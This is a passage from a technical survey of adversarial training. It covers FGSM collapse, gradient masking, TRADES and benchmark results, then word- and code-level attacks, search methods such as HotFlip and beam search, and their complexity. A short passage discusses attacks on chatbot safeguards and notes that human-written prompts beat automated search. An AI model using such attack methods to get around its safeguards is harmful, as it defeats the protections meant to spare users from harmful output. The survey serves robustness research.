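| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Original image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) argue in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that a random start helps FGSM training because it makes the total change shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with its step reduced to 7/255 did almost as well as the random start, with 45.35% accuracy under attack against 45.60%. Wong and colleagues had thought that the random start helped by adding variety, because plain FGSM only ever moves a pixel by the full radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training and then pushing every pixel change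 out to the full radius. Accuracy under attack was 50.64% without the variety, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD training.

Random starts work only up to a certain radius and length of training. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, a random start raised the largest usable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch (pass through the training set) to the 70th. Wong and colleagues' fastest run on CIFAR10 lasted only 15 epochs.

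This happens because the loss stops being close to linear within the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this using the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In one FGSM run, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch, around epoch 23. PGD accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The same thing happened in a network with one layer and four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

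Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for gradients that disagree:

$$\Omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a random change within the radius. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse even at a radius of 32/255, nor did it collapse in a separate run of 200 epochs. Training with the penalty took about three times as long as plain FGSM training because the weight update has to differentiate a gradient.

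Other researchers look for earlier signs of trouble. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) penalises "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss is lower than that of the original image, as in the one-pixel example above. Counting them during training is a check that takes little compute. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights many times per epoch and found that the collapse took only 75 batches. Over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, the cosine between the one-step and PGD attack directions had fallen from 0.79 to 0.32, which measurements taken once per epoch miss.

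Pan also tested the model at points along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the line, while 69–77% of the robustness disappeared, so minimizing the loss did little to push the weights back. Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. This stopped the collapse in every run of a one-step method that otherwise collapsed half the time. It does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

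### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can fail because the gradients contain no useful information, even though the perturbation set includes many changes that would succeed. This is called gradient masking. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner warned of it in their 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Wong and colleagues credit this paper, among others, with defeating proposed defences "en masse".

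Multiplying the scores in a network's last layer by a large number can mask its gradients. Suppose the correct one of two labels leads by 2, which gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.12. If we multiply all scores by 60, the lead becomes 120 and the wrong label's probability falls to about $10^{-52}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the input gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. But the scaling doesn't change any predictions, so every adversarial example for the original network still works on the scaled one. An attacker can avoid the problem by maximising the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, because the gradient of this difference doesn't round to zero.

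Catastrophic overfitting also ends in gradient masking. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, but a ten-step attack still defeated it. A large drop in accuracy when the attacker takes more steps is therefore one sign that the weaker attack failed because of masking rather than because the network was robust.

Another sign is that an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does. An early version of Mądry and colleagues' paper reported that their MNIST network stayed fairly accurate under changes with a Euclidean length of 4.5, which are large enough to confuse a person. A later version added an attack that uses only the network's predictions, and the network proved much more vulnerable than it had appeared under PGD. Mądry and colleagues suspect that the thresholding filters in the network's first layer mask the gradient.

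Attacks computed on a different network should do worse than attacks computed on the target itself, as they did against Madry et al.'s CIFAR10 network. If they do better, that suggests gradient masking. Another check is to enlarge the perturbation radius until the attacker can erase the picture, at which point a working attack must reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

The usual remedy is to evaluate with several different attacks. AutoAttack combines the gradient-free Square Attack, two versions of PGD, and an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Croce and Hein, who invented AutoAttack, ran it on more than 50 defended models and found many whose robustness had been overestimated by over 10 percentage points.

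### Robust overfitting

Training for too long can reduce robustness even if the inner attack stays strong, because the network fits the training images too closely. Accuracy under attack peaks and then slowly declines on the test images, while it keeps rising on the training images. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter drew attention to this "robust overfitting" in 2020.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting are separate problems. With GradAlign, training for more than 30 epochs slightly reduced robustness on the test set but did not cause a collapse.

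Early stopping helps with both catastrophic and robust overfitting, but the choice of images used to measure accuracy matters. Wong and colleagues monitored PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images. This can detect catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, because accuracy on training images keeps rising during robust overfitting. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, instead held back 1,000 CIFAR10 images from training and kept the version of each network with the best PGD accuracy on them.

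Averaging the weights over training is another common measure against robust overfitting. In Pan and Yao's comparison, a PGD-trained network had 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.5% with it, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.4% to 82.4%. Averaging may also help for other reasons, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from reducing robust overfitting.

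### Accuracy on unaltered images and the TRADES loss

PGD training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the loss that Mądry and colleagues minimise contains only altered ones, so it offers no direct way to choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates the two aims:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

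The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of label probabilities that the network computes for $x$, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such list is from another. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises any change in the prediction, with weight $\beta$.

For example, suppose a network gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 after the worst change. The first term is 0.105 and the second is 0.226. A useless network that gives both labels 0.5 on every image has terms of 0.693 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the totals are 0.332 and 0.693, so the first network has the lower loss. With $\beta = 6$, they are 1.463 and 0.693, so the useless network has the lower loss because its output never changes. A real network can often reach a better compromise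 than either of these, but raising $\beta$ still pushes training toward outputs that vary less, even when they are less accurate.

The inner attack in TRADES has to start from a random point, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when $\delta = 0$, so its gradient there is also zero. *Auto-ART* notes that Li and colleagues later found gradient masking in TRADES under some settings.

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks from the RobustBench public leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR10 with a radius of 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images, close to the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues lost. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the average gap was 8.5 points at half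 that radius. These figures may understate the loss, because some of the robust networks were trained on extra images.

### The cost of attack steps

Each attack step needs its own gradient, so an update with $k$ attack steps takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one. The factor is 2 for one step, 8 for seven steps and 41 for the 40 steps that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. Goodwin and colleagues measured a factor of 2.3 for one step on CIFAR10.

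Adversarial training can also be sped up in ways other than reducing the number of attack steps. "Free" adversarial training repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the attack. Wong and colleagues also borrowed a faster learning-rate schedule and 16-bit arithmetic from a competition for quick training. With these, one-step training took 6.3 minutes to reach 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR10, and seven-step training took 17.5 minutes. Mądry and colleagues' code, which trains a different network, took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Using one attack step instead of seven accounts for a factor of only 2.8 in that difference.

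One-step methods have since come close to PGD training. Pan and Yao tested more than twenty fast methods with the same network and schedule and no extra data. NuAT, a one-step method that penalises changes in prediction, reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack after 49 minutes of training. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.5% after 117 minutes. One-step training with only a random start averaged 43.1% and varied by several points between runs.

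### Where image robustness stands

In Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench, the best CIFAR10 result is 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. Amini and colleagues achieved it with a very large residual network that classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy is about four points above the top result on CodeSOTA's tracker and almost 30 points above what Mądry and colleagues reported under a weaker attack. All 98 CIFAR10 entries at this radius date from 2024 or earlier, so the survey contains no evidence of progress on this measure in 2025 or 2026.

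Larger networks and more data probably explain much of the improvement. The best result is about 25 percentage points higher than the 50.5% that Pan and Yao obtained by PGD training of a small network without extra data. The two results differ in network size, training time, data and method, so comparing them cannot show how much each one contributes. Pan and Yao also point out that leading models increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images. They warn that this many generated images may make training and test data less distinct and make the networks look more robust than they are.

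Even with these resources, an attacker can reduce the best network's accuracy by 18 points with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. On ImageNet, the 30 networks in Bunzel's survey average 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255. The ten most robust average 77.9% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary network reaches 91.0%.

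## What breaks when the input is text or code

For images, the attacker changes an input $x$ by adding a vector $\delta$ to it. Nobody can add 0.1 to a word, so for text and code the objective has to refer to the changed input as a whole:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{P}(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(x)$ is the perturbation set, now a finite list of sentences or programs that the attacker may submit in place of $x$. The loss, the average and the minimisation over the weights do not change. The difficulty is deciding what belongs on the list and finding the entry with the highest loss.

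### The weight update still works

Mądry and colleagues state Danskin's theorem for any compact set of changes, and a finite list is compact, so training can still treat the worst input as ordinary data. For a finite list, this can also be shown directly. Suppose the list for the negative review "The film was dull" contains the original, with a loss of 0.3, and versions with "boring" and "slow", with losses of 0.5 and 0.9. Each loss varies continuously with the weights, so a small enough weight change cannot close the gap of 0.4 between "slow" and "boring". Near the current weights, the worst-case loss is therefore the loss on "The film was slow", and the two have the same gradient. The update adjusts the embedding of "slow", but the embedding of "dull" gets no gradient from this example because "dull" is not in the sentence used for the update.

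Ties cause the same problem when the set of possible changes is finite, since the counterexample to Mądry and colleagues' corollary had only two. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* applies Danskin's Descent Direction to text. With a finite list of sentences, this method could in principle use every tied sentence, but it would first have to find them all.

An incomplete search is also easier to interpret than it was for images. If a search evaluates 500 sentences and returns the one with the highest loss, that sentence is the exact maximiser over those 500. The theorem then applies to an attacker limited to those sentences, but gives no assurance about the rest of the list.

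### No norm measures sameness of meaning

Adversarial training gives every input in the perturbation set the original's label, so a reader should agree that the label still fits. Small changes to pixels usually leave the label correct. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the norm ball as a proxy for visual similarity, and robustness inside it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. A robust classifier must handle nearly identical pictures, but a classifier that does so may still fail on a rotated one.

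Text has no comparable distance. If distance is the number of changed words, "The film was not dull" is one deletion away from "The film was dull", although the two reviews have opposite meanings. "I nearly fell asleep" is far from both, although it agrees with "The film was dull". Distances between embeddings are no more reliable, because networks learn embeddings largely from the contexts words occur in, and "good" and "bad" occur in many of the same contexts.

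Researchers therefore build the list of allowed inputs from rules that generate candidates. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness in terms of the input space, the output space, the attacker's goals and the family of admissible attacks. It also distinguishes resistance to the worst admissible attack from stability of the output under small changes; a model can be stable under most changes and still fail on one sentence.

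Every common rule sometimes generates a candidate that no longer deserves the original label:

| Source of candidates | Original | Candidate | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym list | "This movie is bad!" | "This movie is tough!" | The words share one sense, but a tough film can be a good one |
| Embedding neighbours | "This movie is bad!" | "This movie is wicked!" | "Wicked" can be praise |
| Language-model proposals | "The film was dull" | "The film was superb" | Both words fit the gap |
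| Character edits | "not worth seeing" | "now worth seeing" | One changed letter makes a different word |
| Paraphrase | "played a part in" the bombings | "took a shot in" the bombings | The sentence makes a different claim |

The first two candidates come from attacks on film reviews in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021). The paraphrase comes from a news report that Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, altered to fool a fake-news detector. The other two are invented. A reader would probably still call the full film reviews negative because other complaints remain, but the swap could reverse the verdict of a one-line review.

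Liu and colleagues took the embedding neighbours in the table from counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. These embeddings still turned "a poor script" into "a needy script". Language models are good at proposing words that fit the grammar and the context, but an antonym usually fits both, so language models work better as a filter on candidates from another source than as the only source.

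Character edits can be very effective, and readers can usually still recover the misspelt words. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) reduced a character-based news classifier from 90% accuracy to the level of random guessing by changing five characters. Liu and colleagues object that such edits often break the grammar and look unnatural, and cite evidence that defenders can counter them easily. Paraphrases can be fluent, but they change so much of the sentence that it is hard to ensure the meaning survives.

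Liu and colleagues also asked people to judge altered reviews. Their attack replaced words with others that share the same sememes, which are basic units of meaning in a dictionary called HowNet. Three film fans labelled 100 altered reviews from each of two search methods. Their majority verdict matched the original label for 78% and 79% of the altered reviews, against 87% of unaltered ones. The alterations therefore seem to have made people disagree with the label on roughly one in twelve more reviews, though with samples of this size the true figure could be several points higher or lower. The readers also found the altered reviews less natural, rating them about 2.7 on a scale from 0 (machine-generated) to 4 (human-written), compared with 3.46 for the originals.

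Wrong candidates harm training as well as evaluation. Suppose "The film was superb" is on the list of candidates for the negative review "The film was dull", and is also a training example labelled positive. If the classifier gives this sentence a probability $p$ of being positive, the worst-case losses for the two examples are at least $-\ln(1-p)$ and $-\ln p$. The sum of these bounds is smallest at $p=0.5$, where it equals $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$, so training would push the classifier towards a probability of 0.5 for a clearly positive sentence.

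A stricter filter removes some of these candidates, but it also removes legitimate attacks. Rules that check each word separately can still allow a bad sentence, as when reasonable substitutes for "hot" and "dog" ruin "hot dog". The filter can instead score the whole sentence, for example with a language model, but then the substitutes allowed for one word depend on those chosen for the others.

The perturbation set is even harder to define for large language models. A film-review classifier should give the same label when the wording changes slightly, so its perturbation set contains texts close to the original review. A chatbot should never give harmful instructions, whatever the prompt, so there is no original text to define the set around. Rando and colleagues conclude that attacks on such safeguards have no meaningful bound. The maximum prompt length keeps the set finite, so Danskin's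 theorem still applies, but the set contains practically every text within that length. Some of those texts are uninteresting, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage that the user has already typed.

### Programs have a sharper criterion

Two programs are equivalent if they produce the same output for every input, so equivalence doesn't depend on a reader's judgement. For example, renaming `total` to `a` in `total = price * quantity` doesn't affect how the program behaves, as long as every later use changes too and no other variable is called `a`. Changing the single character `*` to `+` produces a different program. An edit that keeps the program equivalent, such as the renaming, is called a semantics-preserving transformation, and a programmer can use the rules of the language to show that it is safe.

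No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Researchers instead build the set of allowed programs from edits that always preserve behaviour, such as renaming, inserting code that never runs, and swapping two statements that do not affect each other. Every program in this set is equivalent to the original, but the set leaves out many other equivalent programs.

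Some of these edits have no natural limit. An attacker who can insert any amount of unused code can choose from infinitely many programs. That set is not compact, and the loss may have no maximum on it, so the designer has to cap the length or number of insertions before Danskin's theorem applies.

An edit that preserves a program's behaviour is guaranteed to preserve its label only if the label depends only on behaviour. Malware detection, one of the applications Lei and colleagues list for their method, meets this condition because renaming variables doesn't make a virus harmless. But a model that warns about confusing variable names should change its answer when the names change.

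### Small steps round back to the same word

With word embeddings, PGD can still take a small gradient step, but the projection that follows can undo it.

Suppose a model uses two-number embeddings, with "good" at $(1,0)$ and "fine" at $(0,1)$. The gradient at "good" points towards "fine", and the attack takes a step to $(0.8, 0.2)$. No word has that embedding, so projection replaces it with the nearest word. The distance to "good" is 0.28 and the distance to "fine" is 1.13, so the attack returns to "good". Every later step starts from the same place with the same gradient, so the attack never reaches "fine".

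Rounding only at the end avoids this, but the search can then follow the loss to points that don't correspond to any word. For example, if the points between the two words are written as $(1-t,\,t)$ and the loss there is $0.2 + 4t(1-t)$, the loss is 0.2 at "good" ($t=0$), rises to 1.2 halfway, and returns to 0.2 at "fine" ($t=1$). An attack that starts at "good" and changes $t$ in steps of 0.2 ends up alternating between $t=0.4$ and $t=0.6$, where the loss is 1.16. Rounding gives either "good" or "fine", which both have a loss of 0.2, so nobody can produce the higher loss by typing a word.

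A third possibility is to skip the intermediate points and use the gradient to estimate the loss at each candidate word. Lei and colleagues show that this makes the search easy. If $v_i$ is the current embedding of word $i$, $v_i'$ is that of a substitute, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to $v_i$, the estimated gain is

$$\sum_i g_i\cdot(v_i' - v_i).$$

Each word contributes its own term, so the attacker can pick the best substitute for every word separately. With 20 words and eight substitutes each, this takes 160 products of short vectors. If the attacker may change only five words, the best attack changes the five whose best substitutes give the largest positive gains.

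The estimate is reliable only near the current embeddings, since for a smooth model its error can grow with the square of the distance. In the example above, the slope at "good" is 4, so the estimated loss at "fine" is 4.2, while the true loss is 0.2. Lei and colleagues attribute the poor results of embedding-gradient attacks to the fact that synonyms can be far apart and that units such as ReLU make the model less smooth. Yang and colleagues tested a version that picks words at random and replaces each with the word whose direction best matches the signs of the gradient. They rated its success rate "Low", the worst of the six methods they compared. An attacker can still use the gradient to choose which words to try, but has to run the model on the actual sentence to learn its loss.

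### How many sentences there are

If word $i$ has a set $B_i$ of substitutes, and the attacker may replace it with one of them or leave it alone, the number of possible sentences is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+|B_i|\big).$$

If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight possible substitutes, there are $9^{20}$, or about $1.2\times10^{19}$, possible sentences, including the original. A computer that evaluated a million sentences per second would need about 385,000 years to check them all.

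A limit on the number of changed words reduces the count. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it changed more than a quarter of the words, which for this sentence means more than five. There are then

$$\sum_{j=0}^{5}\binom{20}{j}\,8^j \approx 5.3\times10^{8}$$

sentences, which the same computer could evaluate in about nine minutes. That is feasible for checking one sentence, but not for training. One pass through 25,000 such sentences would take about five months, and training needs several passes with new attacks each time.

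Allowing more replacement words has a similar effect, even when the attacker changes only a few words in the input. Yang and colleagues allowed any of the 500 most frequent words as a replacement. With five positions already chosen, there are $500^5$, or about $3\times10^{13}$, ways to fill them.

The size of the set is only part of the problem. A CIFAR10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and with a radius of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, each can take up to 17 whole values. The ball around one picture therefore contains up to about $10^{3780}$ pictures that a file can store, far more than the number of sentences above. Seven or twenty gradient steps are still enough to find one with a high loss, because nearby pictures have similar losses and the gradient indicates which way the loss rises. In text, replacing one word can change the loss a lot, and the effect can depend on which other words the attacker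 has replaced.

### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

Liu and colleagues write word substitution as a problem about sets. All substitutes for all positions go into one pool $V$. A changed sentence corresponds to a subset $S$ of the pool that contains at most one substitute for each position, and the attacker wants to maximise the model's score $f(S)$ for the wrong answer:

$$\max_{S\subseteq V} f(S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |S\cap B_i|\le 1\ \text{for every position } i.$$

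A rule that divides a pool into groups and limits how many items may come from each is called a partition matroid constraint. Maximising a general function under such a constraint is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in a time polynomial in the size of the input would also solve every problem in NP quickly, including thousands of well-known puzzles and planning problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. (For some sets of program transformations, the search is PSPACE-hard, which is a stronger result.)

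Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best attack on text is NP-hard by reducing subset sum to it. Subset sum is the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to exactly a target. If the numbers are 4, 7, 9 and 14 and the target is 20, the corresponding sentence has four words with those numbers as embeddings, and each word has one substitute with embedding 0. The model adds up the embeddings, and its score is highest when the total is closest to 20. The attacker's best sentence keeps the first three words and replaces the fourth, because $4+7+9=20$. An algorithm that always found the best sentence would therefore solve subset sum. The number of possible sentences doubles with each added word, from 16 for four words to about a trillion for forty.

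The formula in Lei and colleagues' proof has the attacker maximise the distance to the target, but the argument works only if the attacker minimises it. With the sign corrected, the score is concave, so the proof doesn't support their claim that the problem is hard even for some convex classifiers. The claim is still true. If each word $i$ has one substitute, and $z_i$ is 1 when the attacker uses it and 0 otherwise, then the sum of $(z_i-z_j)^2$ over chosen pairs of words is a convex score. Maximising it means dividing the words into two groups so that as many of the chosen pairs as possible are split, which is the NP-hard maximum-cut problem. This version also avoids a limitation of subset sum, which is hard only when the numbers have many digits.

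These NP-hardness results concern the worst case over all possible models. A model can be hard to attack optimally because it was built to encode a puzzle, and there is no particular reason to expect training on film reviews to produce such a model. An attacker also needs only a sentence that fools the model, not the best one, and there may be many such sentences. NP-hardness doesn't distinguish text from images either. Finding the worst change to an image inside a max-norm ball is also NP-hard for ReLU networks in general, yet PGD usually finds changes that raise the loss enough to be useful for training.

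Training depends on how hard the search is on typical inputs. It helps the search if the attacker's score is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, so a substitution adds less when more substitutions are already in place. If the score also never falls as the attacker gains options, adding the best change at each step achieves at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible score. Lei and colleagues proved that submodularity holds for two simplified types of text classifier, including a recurrent network whose memory is a single number.

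Real classifiers rarely have this property. Liu and colleagues checked 100 texts from each of three data sets and found a submodular score for only one of the 300. In one film review, a substitution raised the model's probability for the wrong label by 2.9 millionths on its own, but by 4.8 millionths after "cinema" had replaced another word. Their test is slightly stricter than Lei and colleagues' condition, because it considers sets of particular substitutes rather than sets of positions where the attacker may pick the best substitute. The result still suggests that the 63% guarantee seldom applies.

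A search can do well without a guarantee of finding the maximum. Liu and colleagues evaluated every allowed version of one review sentence and found that a local search, which repeatedly makes the best single-word change, came close to the true maximum. On a larger set of short reviews, the local search succeeded against BERT, a widely used language model, in 89.57% of cases, and a very different method based on a population of candidate sentences succeeded in 89.40%. The similar success rates suggest that the remaining sentences have few successful substitutions, or perhaps none. The local search needed an average of 344 model evaluations per sentence and the population method needed 1,642, compared with seven gradients for the PGD attack used to train on CIFAR10.

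Weaker searches miss many more successful attacks. In another experiment on film reviews, Liu and colleagues changed only the search, keeping the same candidate words and victim model, and the attack success rate rose from 78.59% to 92.94%. The share of reviews on which the model seemed robust fell from 21.4% to 7.1%, so two thirds of its apparent robustness had come from a poor search.

### Why the evidence from images does not carry over

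Mądry and colleagues found that PGD restarts reached similar losses, and took this as evidence that the inner problem is tractable. Their experiment relied on having gradients throughout the ball and on every point in it being an image the attacker could submit. A list of sentences has no valid inputs between its entries for gradient steps to pass through. A local maximum also means something different there, for example a sentence whose loss no single-word change can increase. Whether such sentences have similar losses depends on the list and on which changes count as one step.

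Runs of an attack will probably agree less on text than on images. An attack on an image combines thousands of small changes, so different combinations can raise the loss by about the same amount. A short review may contain only five words worth changing, each with a few substitutes, and the loss can depend heavily on finding one particular pair of substitutions. This explanation is plausible, but it is not a measured result.

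The text version of this experiment starts local searches from many random allowed sentences, compares the final losses, and checks them against full enumeration where the list of allowed sentences is short enough. Liu and colleagues did the last step for one sentence, with one model and one list of substitutes, which is little evidence of how often the search comes close to the maximum loss in other cases.

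Rando and colleagues observe that automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people and consistently found the worst cases, whereas attacks written by people still beat automated ones on large language models. If a person can find a more effective prompt than the search did, the search has not found the maximum. Their paper describes discrete optimisation over prompts as extremely inefficient and close to random search.

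A slow, weak attack makes a defence look good in tests, but it makes adversarial training difficult because the defender has to run the attack on every training example. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) left open whether attacks on language models would continue to need several orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in other domains. It suggested that much better text optimisers would make the security of language models more like that of computer vision. Such optimisers would expose more weaknesses, but they would also give defenders a fast, strong attack to train against, as PGD does for images.

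### What can replace the inner step

One option is to search the discrete set of allowed inputs directly, without covering all of it. Every example the search finds is a text an attacker could submit, and the weight update is correct for the texts it evaluated. But the highest loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a network can appear robust because the search was too short.

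Another approach is to replace the list with a continuous set that contains it, such as a region of embedding space, and take gradient steps there. This is fast, but the point with the highest loss in the larger set may not correspond to any sentence. In the example with "good" and "fine", the highest loss is 1.2 in the continuous set and 0.2 among the real words.

One can also compute an upper bound on the loss over all allowed texts without finding the worst one. The bound and the search then enclose the true value:

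$$\text{loss found by search}\;\le\;\max_{x'\in\mathcal{P}(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\;\le\;\text{computed bound}.$$

If the bound is low enough, no sentence on the list can change the prediction. A high bound may mean that the network is vulnerable or that the bound is loose.

Finally, one can train another model to write the attacks, which moves most of the search computation into that model's training. Yang and colleagues did this with their Gumbel Attack, in which a network learns which words to change and what to replace them with. They rated it more efficient but less successful than their word-by-word search. For a chatbot, a model that writes whole prompts can also try attacks that no list of word substitutes contains, though the resulting defence can only be as broad as the attacks the model generates.

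## Searching over real word substitutions during training

A search over the allowed sentences returns text that an attacker could submit, so training can treat it like any other labelled example. The training loop has the same form as for images, with a search in place of PGD:

1. List the allowed substitutes for each word of each training text, and limit how many words may change. The filters for grammar and meaning are slow, so it saves time to run them once, before training.
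2. Take a small batch of texts. For each one, search the allowed sentences for one with a high loss under the current weights. Stop when the model misclassifies a sentence or the search has used up its budget of model evaluations.
3. Give each sentence found the original's label.
4. Take one weight step on the original and altered texts together.
5. Discard the altered texts and continue with the next batch.

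Mądry and colleagues trained on altered inputs only. The text methods in this section also keep the loss on the original, as in the objective that Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, use:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\,L(\theta,A(\theta,x,y),y)\big]$$

Here $A(\theta,x,y)$ is the sentence that the search returns, and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, is the weight of the adversarial loss.

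### Estimating the effect of a swap from one gradient

The most direct search runs the model on every allowed swap. For a 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word, that takes 160 evaluations to choose the first change. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, replaced these evaluations with an estimate. If $v$ is the embedding of the current token, $v'$ that of a candidate, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$, then

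$$\text{predicted gain} = (v'-v)\cdot g.$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give $g$ for every position in the text, which is enough to rank all the single swaps.

For example, suppose the current word has embedding $(1, 0)$ and gradient $(-0.5, 2)$. A candidate at $(0.8, 0.3)$ differs from it by $(-0.2, 0.3)$, so the predicted gain is $0.1+0.6=0.7$. A candidate at $(0, 1)$ differs by $(-1, 1)$, so the predicted gain is $0.5+2=2.5$.

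Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same estimate with one-hot vectors. The gradient with respect to a one-hot vector has one entry per vocabulary token, and the predicted gain is the new token's entry minus the old one's. By the chain rule, each entry is the dot product of the token's embedding and $g$. In this example, the entries are $-0.5$ for the current word and 0.2 and 2 for the candidates, so the predicted gains are again 0.7 and 2.5.

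The second candidate is about four times as far away as the first, so its estimated gain is less reliable. Suppose the loss curves downward, and each true gain falls short of the estimate by 1.2 times the squared distance. The true gains are then about 0.54 and 0.10, so the first candidate is better. The attacker therefore has to run the model on the most promising candidates before choosing one.

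Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a news classifier that reads text character by character. An attack that recomputed the gradient after each change fooled the ordinary classifier on 98.2% of the test articles. The attack succeeded on 69.3% against a classifier trained on HotFlip examples, 95.6% against one trained on random character changes, and 87.4% against one trained on perturbed embeddings. Training on HotFlip examples also reduced the error on unaltered articles from 8.27% to 7.65%.

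To save time, they had trained against a weaker attack that chose all its character changes from a single gradient. They attribute most of the remaining vulnerability to this difference. The method worked less well on whole words because most swaps failed their filters for meaning and grammar. With one or two swaps per sentence, they fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

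### Greedy, beam and best-first search

An attack usually needs several changes that work well together. Greedy search makes the single change that raises the loss most, then repeats this on the resulting sentence, never undoing a change. Beam search keeps several of the best sentences at each step and tries further changes to each. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes greedy search as beam search with a beam width of one. Best-first search puts every sentence it evaluates in a queue and always makes its next changes to the one with the highest loss, so it can return to an earlier sentence when further changes to a promising one don't raise the loss.

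Suppose a sentence has a loss of 0.2 and the attacker may make two of three changes. Changes A, B and C give losses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 on their own. The pairs AB and AC give 0.6, and BC gives 1.5. With two labels, the model is wrong when the loss exceeds 0.693, so only BC causes an error.

| Search | Kept after one change | Pairs evaluated | Highest loss | Evaluations for two changes, 20 words with 8 substitutes each |
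|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A | AB, AC | 0.6 | 312 |
| Beam of width two | A and B | AB, AC, BC | 1.5 | up to 464 |
| Best-first | A, B and C | AB and AC, then BC | 1.5 | depends on the budget |

The beam could equally have kept C instead of B and still reached BC. If a fourth change, D, had given a loss of 0.4 on its own, the beam would have kept A and D and missed BC. Best-first search would still have B and C in its queue and would reach BC if its budget were large enough. Checking every version of the 20-word sentence with one or two changes would take 12,320 evaluations.

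Lei and colleagues instead pick the five words with the largest gradients and evaluate every combination of their substitutes, so their search would find BC if both words were among the five. They compared it with one-word-at-a-time greedy search on a convolutional network, using the same substitutes and allowing 20% of the words to change. The attack success rate rose from 28.4% to 45.4% on fake news, from 24.9% to 45.3% on spam and from 45.0% to 55.9% on Yelp reviews, and their search took about a quarter of the time. They left dropout on during the attack, which is unusual and may explain part of the advantage. Dropout made the model's output vary at random, and they note that this noise can hide the effect of a single swap.

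### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

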